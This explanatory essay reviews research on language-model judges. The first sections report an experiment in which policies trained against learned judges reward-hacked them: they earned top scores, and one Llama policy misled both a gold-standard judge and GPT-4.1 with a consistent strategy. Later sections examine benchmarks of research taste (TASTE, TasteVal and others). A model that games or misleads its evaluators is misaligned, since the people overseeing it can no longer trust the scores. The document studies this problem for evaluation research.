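The sizes in that example are roughly those of an experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They tested whether judges that do better on static tests also produce better policies. For a consistent standard, they treated the verdicts of a large model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as correct by definition and called it the gold-standard judge.

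1. The gold-standard judge scored answers to a wide range of prompts from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples.
2. The researchers trained smaller judges, built on Qwen3 models, to predict these scores. Non-reasoning judges learned by SFT to output a score straight away. Reasoning judges learned by SFT to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and then trained with GRPO.
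3. These judges supplied the reward for training three kinds of policy, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used new prompts and lasted up to 1,200 steps.
4. The gold-standard judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

In the GRPO stage of step 2, a judge that predicted ŝ when the gold-standard score was s earned

R = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81,

or −1 if its output contained no valid score. An error of one point still earned 0.99, and an error of three points earned 0.89. This stage mainly taught the judges to follow the format. After SFT, 5 to 10% of their outputs were malformed, and after GRPO less than 1% were.

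Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their score from the gold-standard judge rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

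When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters instead, the gold-standard judge's scores for them rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. The scores ended high, so the reasoning judges had worked by the experiment's own measure.

### High scores from misleading answers

The researchers then read the policies' answers and found that the Llama policy trained with the smaller reasoning judge was getting its high scores by misleading the judge. It used the same strategy consistently across the 100 examples they inspected. The late jump in scores probably came when policies discovered such strategies. Liu and colleagues had already added safeguards to the judge's instructions after seeing misleading answers in early trials. They now added rules aimed at this particular strategy, but the gold-standard judge still failed to detect it.

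The strategy also worked outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which a language model compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The judge in these tests was GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, and the prompts were different too. The researchers tested the Llama policy and a second one, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
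|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pairwise judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B policy, pointwise judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |

(Figures are win rates against the baseline, in per cent, adjusted for style.)

As a judge, GPT-4.1 ranked a model with 8 billion parameters above itself on both sets of prompts in the pairwise case. The policies built on the two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark, so such a strategy doesn't always transfer. When it does, the score alone doesn't reveal it. Switching to a different judge model is therefore a weak safeguard, which fits the evidence that models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

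Training also took about six times as long with a pairwise judge as with a pointwise one. Each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won against the other answers in its group, so the number of comparisons grew with the square of the group size. Because training was so slow, the researchers ran only a small pairwise experiment.

### Why agreement didn't predict the result

Before any policy training, the researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and, on the scale used here, 100 for perfect agreement.

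| Judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with written criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, SFT then GRPO | 85.9 | High scores |
| Reasoning, 8B, SFT then GRPO | 89.3 | High scores |

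The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while one that scored almost four points lower did not. The clearest comparison is between the 4-billion-parameter judges, which differed by less than one point in agreement, yet only the one that had imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning produced high-scoring policies.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Policies trained with the shortest-reasoning judge showed the most reward hacking, and those trained with the longest-reasoning judge did best.

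A judge that learns to imitate another model's reasoning may also learn its weaknesses, in which case a policy that misleads the copy will mislead the original too. A judge trained only on scores would have more weaknesses that the gold-standard judge doesn't share, so the gold-standard judge could detect answers that exploited them. This would explain why the high scores appeared only after imitation, though the experiment didn't test it directly. If this explanation is right, the gold-standard scores partly measured how similar the two judges' mistakes were, which makes them weaker evidence that reasoning makes judges harder to fool.

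Premise 4 was that a checker must be trustworthy on the case at hand. The gold-standard judge was trustworthy enough to expose the first kind of reward hacking but not the second, which people found only by reading the answers. The gold-standard scores were still rising, so they gave developers no reason to avoid the problem by stopping training early. Frick and colleagues ran a sounder test, in which people voted on the trained policies' answers. Tests of this kind take a lot of computing. A full training run by Liu and colleagues took about 120 hours, with 32 processors for the policy and another 32 for a reasoning judge.

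### Judging research proposals

For some questions, such as which of two research projects deserves funding, even careful people can't say with confidence which answer is better. Carrying out both projects would help, but it would take months, and people might still disagree about which result mattered more. AI developers want evaluators for such questions because they hope to automate parts of research, including research on AI safety.

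Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can predict which safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. They started from 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in response to the questions. The final collection had 45 questions with three proposals each.

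Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety assessed the proposals, with four working on each question. They first scored the proposals alone from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured the quality of these preferences by how often they matched those of the two researchers in the other pair.

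At first they matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Confidence and discussion both seem to have been necessary, since agreement was 59% for strong confidence before discussion and 42% for medium confidence after it. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion did more than pool two opinions.

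The benchmark keeps only confident, post-discussion preferences in which one researcher scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and it uses no proposal more than ten times. This leaves 92 pairs. The researchers estimate that other experts agree with 77% of the labels.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. Kimi K3 matched 59%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41%. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting and scored 48% at its lowest. Newer models were not clearly better than older ones. Opus 5, the most recent of the 19, scored 51%, while Haiku 4.5, the oldest, scored 56%.

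One reason for the low scores is that the judges gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, which they had been instructed to ignore. This was the main basis for 42% of their verdicts when both proposals responded to the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs with different questions but only 31% of pairs with the same question. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

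The models also weighted qualities differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' verdicts correlated with their own importance ratings at 0.56 to 0.83 and were nearly unrelated to their novelty ratings. The researchers' labels correlated more with the models' novelty ratings (0.36 to 0.51) than with their importance ratings (no more than 0.23). So the models could recognise a quality that the researchers seemed to reward, but gave it little weight in their verdicts.

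### What 92 pairs can show

A judge that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 tests. Fable 5 got 55 pairs right, which is at the top edge of this range. One guessing judge would do at least this well about 4% of the time, but if all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have done so about half the time. Fable 5's score alone is therefore not evidence of real skill. Its improvement with more reasoning is some evidence, because the improvement also appeared in a second format, where models scored one proposal at a time.

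A score below chance is likewise compatible with guessing unless the model gets fewer than about 37 pairs right. A model can also score below chance by consistently applying a standard the experts reject, as Fable 5 seems to have done on pairs with the same question.

The effective sample is smaller than 92, because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals. Four of these appear ten times each, and 40 pairs contain at least one of them. A model that misjudges one of these four can get ten pairs wrong. On the other 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and estimated human agreement was about 70%. That gap is eight points, or about four pairs, compared with 17 points across all 92.

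Rankings also changed with the wording of the task. In the main test, models predicted a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues instead asked for the model's own opinion, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, level with Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model from 2025. Haiku's score dropped noticeably when the four common proposals were removed. Without the researchers' scoring instructions, Fable 5 scored 46%.

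TASTE is therefore good evidence that these models didn't match the experts nearly as well as the experts matched one another on the full set. It can't show which of the models is best, or whether models are improving.

The human figure comes from people who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers agreed that it would be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers after discussion. Before discussion, even confident preferences with a two-point gap matched other researchers' scores only 59% of the time on proposals from different questions. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

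### When experts disagree

The 77% also limits how much a score on the benchmark can mean. Suppose that every pair has one truly better proposal, and that experts make independent errors at the same rate. If each expert is right with probability q, two experts agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Setting this to 0.77 gives q = 0.87. A judge that always chose the better proposal would then score 87%, because 13% of the labels would be wrong. On the same assumptions, a judge that scored 60% would be choosing the better proposal about 64% of the time.

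It isn't obvious, however, that every pair has a better proposal. Baig and colleagues had a language model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause:

| Main cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
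| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Confusing text | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

About a third of these disagreements come from ordinary mistakes or gaps in knowledge, which discussion can correct. Disagreements about whether a technique will work have a right answer that nobody knows yet, and experiments might settle them. In both cases it makes sense to call one verdict wrong. But if one researcher cares more about novelty and another about feasibility, they may still disagree however much information they have. Choosing a reference verdict in such a case means choosing whose priorities the judge should adopt.

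In TASTE, those priorities come from a few people. Each label is a single researcher's preference, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. On 16 pairs, most comparisons with the other researchers' scores contradicted the label. A judge trained on labels like these could raise its score by learning one person's preferences.

Something like this happened when Baig and colleagues put examples of the researchers' scores and comments into the models' prompts, which involves no training but uses the same information a training set would. Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 48% to 54%, while Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules about which techniques a given researcher liked. One explanation based its prediction on a researcher's tendency to mark down projects that relied on synthetic data.

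Filtering for agreement makes labels more reliable, but it also limits the benchmark to clearer cases by removing pairs where the expert felt unsure or gave the proposals similar scores. A research organisation would most want help with those decisions, and a judge that does well on clear cases may not be useful on close ones.

### Using results in place of expert opinion

Labels can also come from what happens after the research begins. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments. A model designs experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the model decides what to try next. Its score depends on how much compute it needs to match the best human expert on each of eight tasks. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the experts (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37).

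This result and TASTE's can both be right because the two benchmarks test different abilities. Sherburn's tasks specify the problem and a score to improve, so experiments can show whether a decision was good. TASTE tests judgement about which problem and approach are worth pursuing. Its labels can't distinguish a model with poor judgement from one with sound judgement that differs from the experts'.

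Later publications can also substitute for an answer key. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature as of 2025, had them write proposals, and compared the proposals with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. The comparison needs no expert panel and covers more than 90,000 proposals. However, its standard is whatever a field chose to work on, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss.

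*TastyBench* (2025) ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, so it also gets labels without experts. The paper acknowledges that this measure favours practical improvements to algorithms, because many later papers can use them. A judge trained on citations might therefore learn to undervalue safety research, much of which concerns the behaviour of future systems.

Ninety-two expert preferences are too few to train a judge, but labels from results could be plentiful enough. Baig and colleagues propose TASTE as a held-out test for training methods, so that developers could train on one kind of question and check the effect on another. It is unknown whether such training would carry over. In the discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers expected models to improve quickly at research decisions that experiments can score, but was uncertain how much this would help with decisions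 that only people can assess. The same researcher doubted that progress on one human-judged benchmark transfers well to others, because if it did, models would probably already be much stronger.
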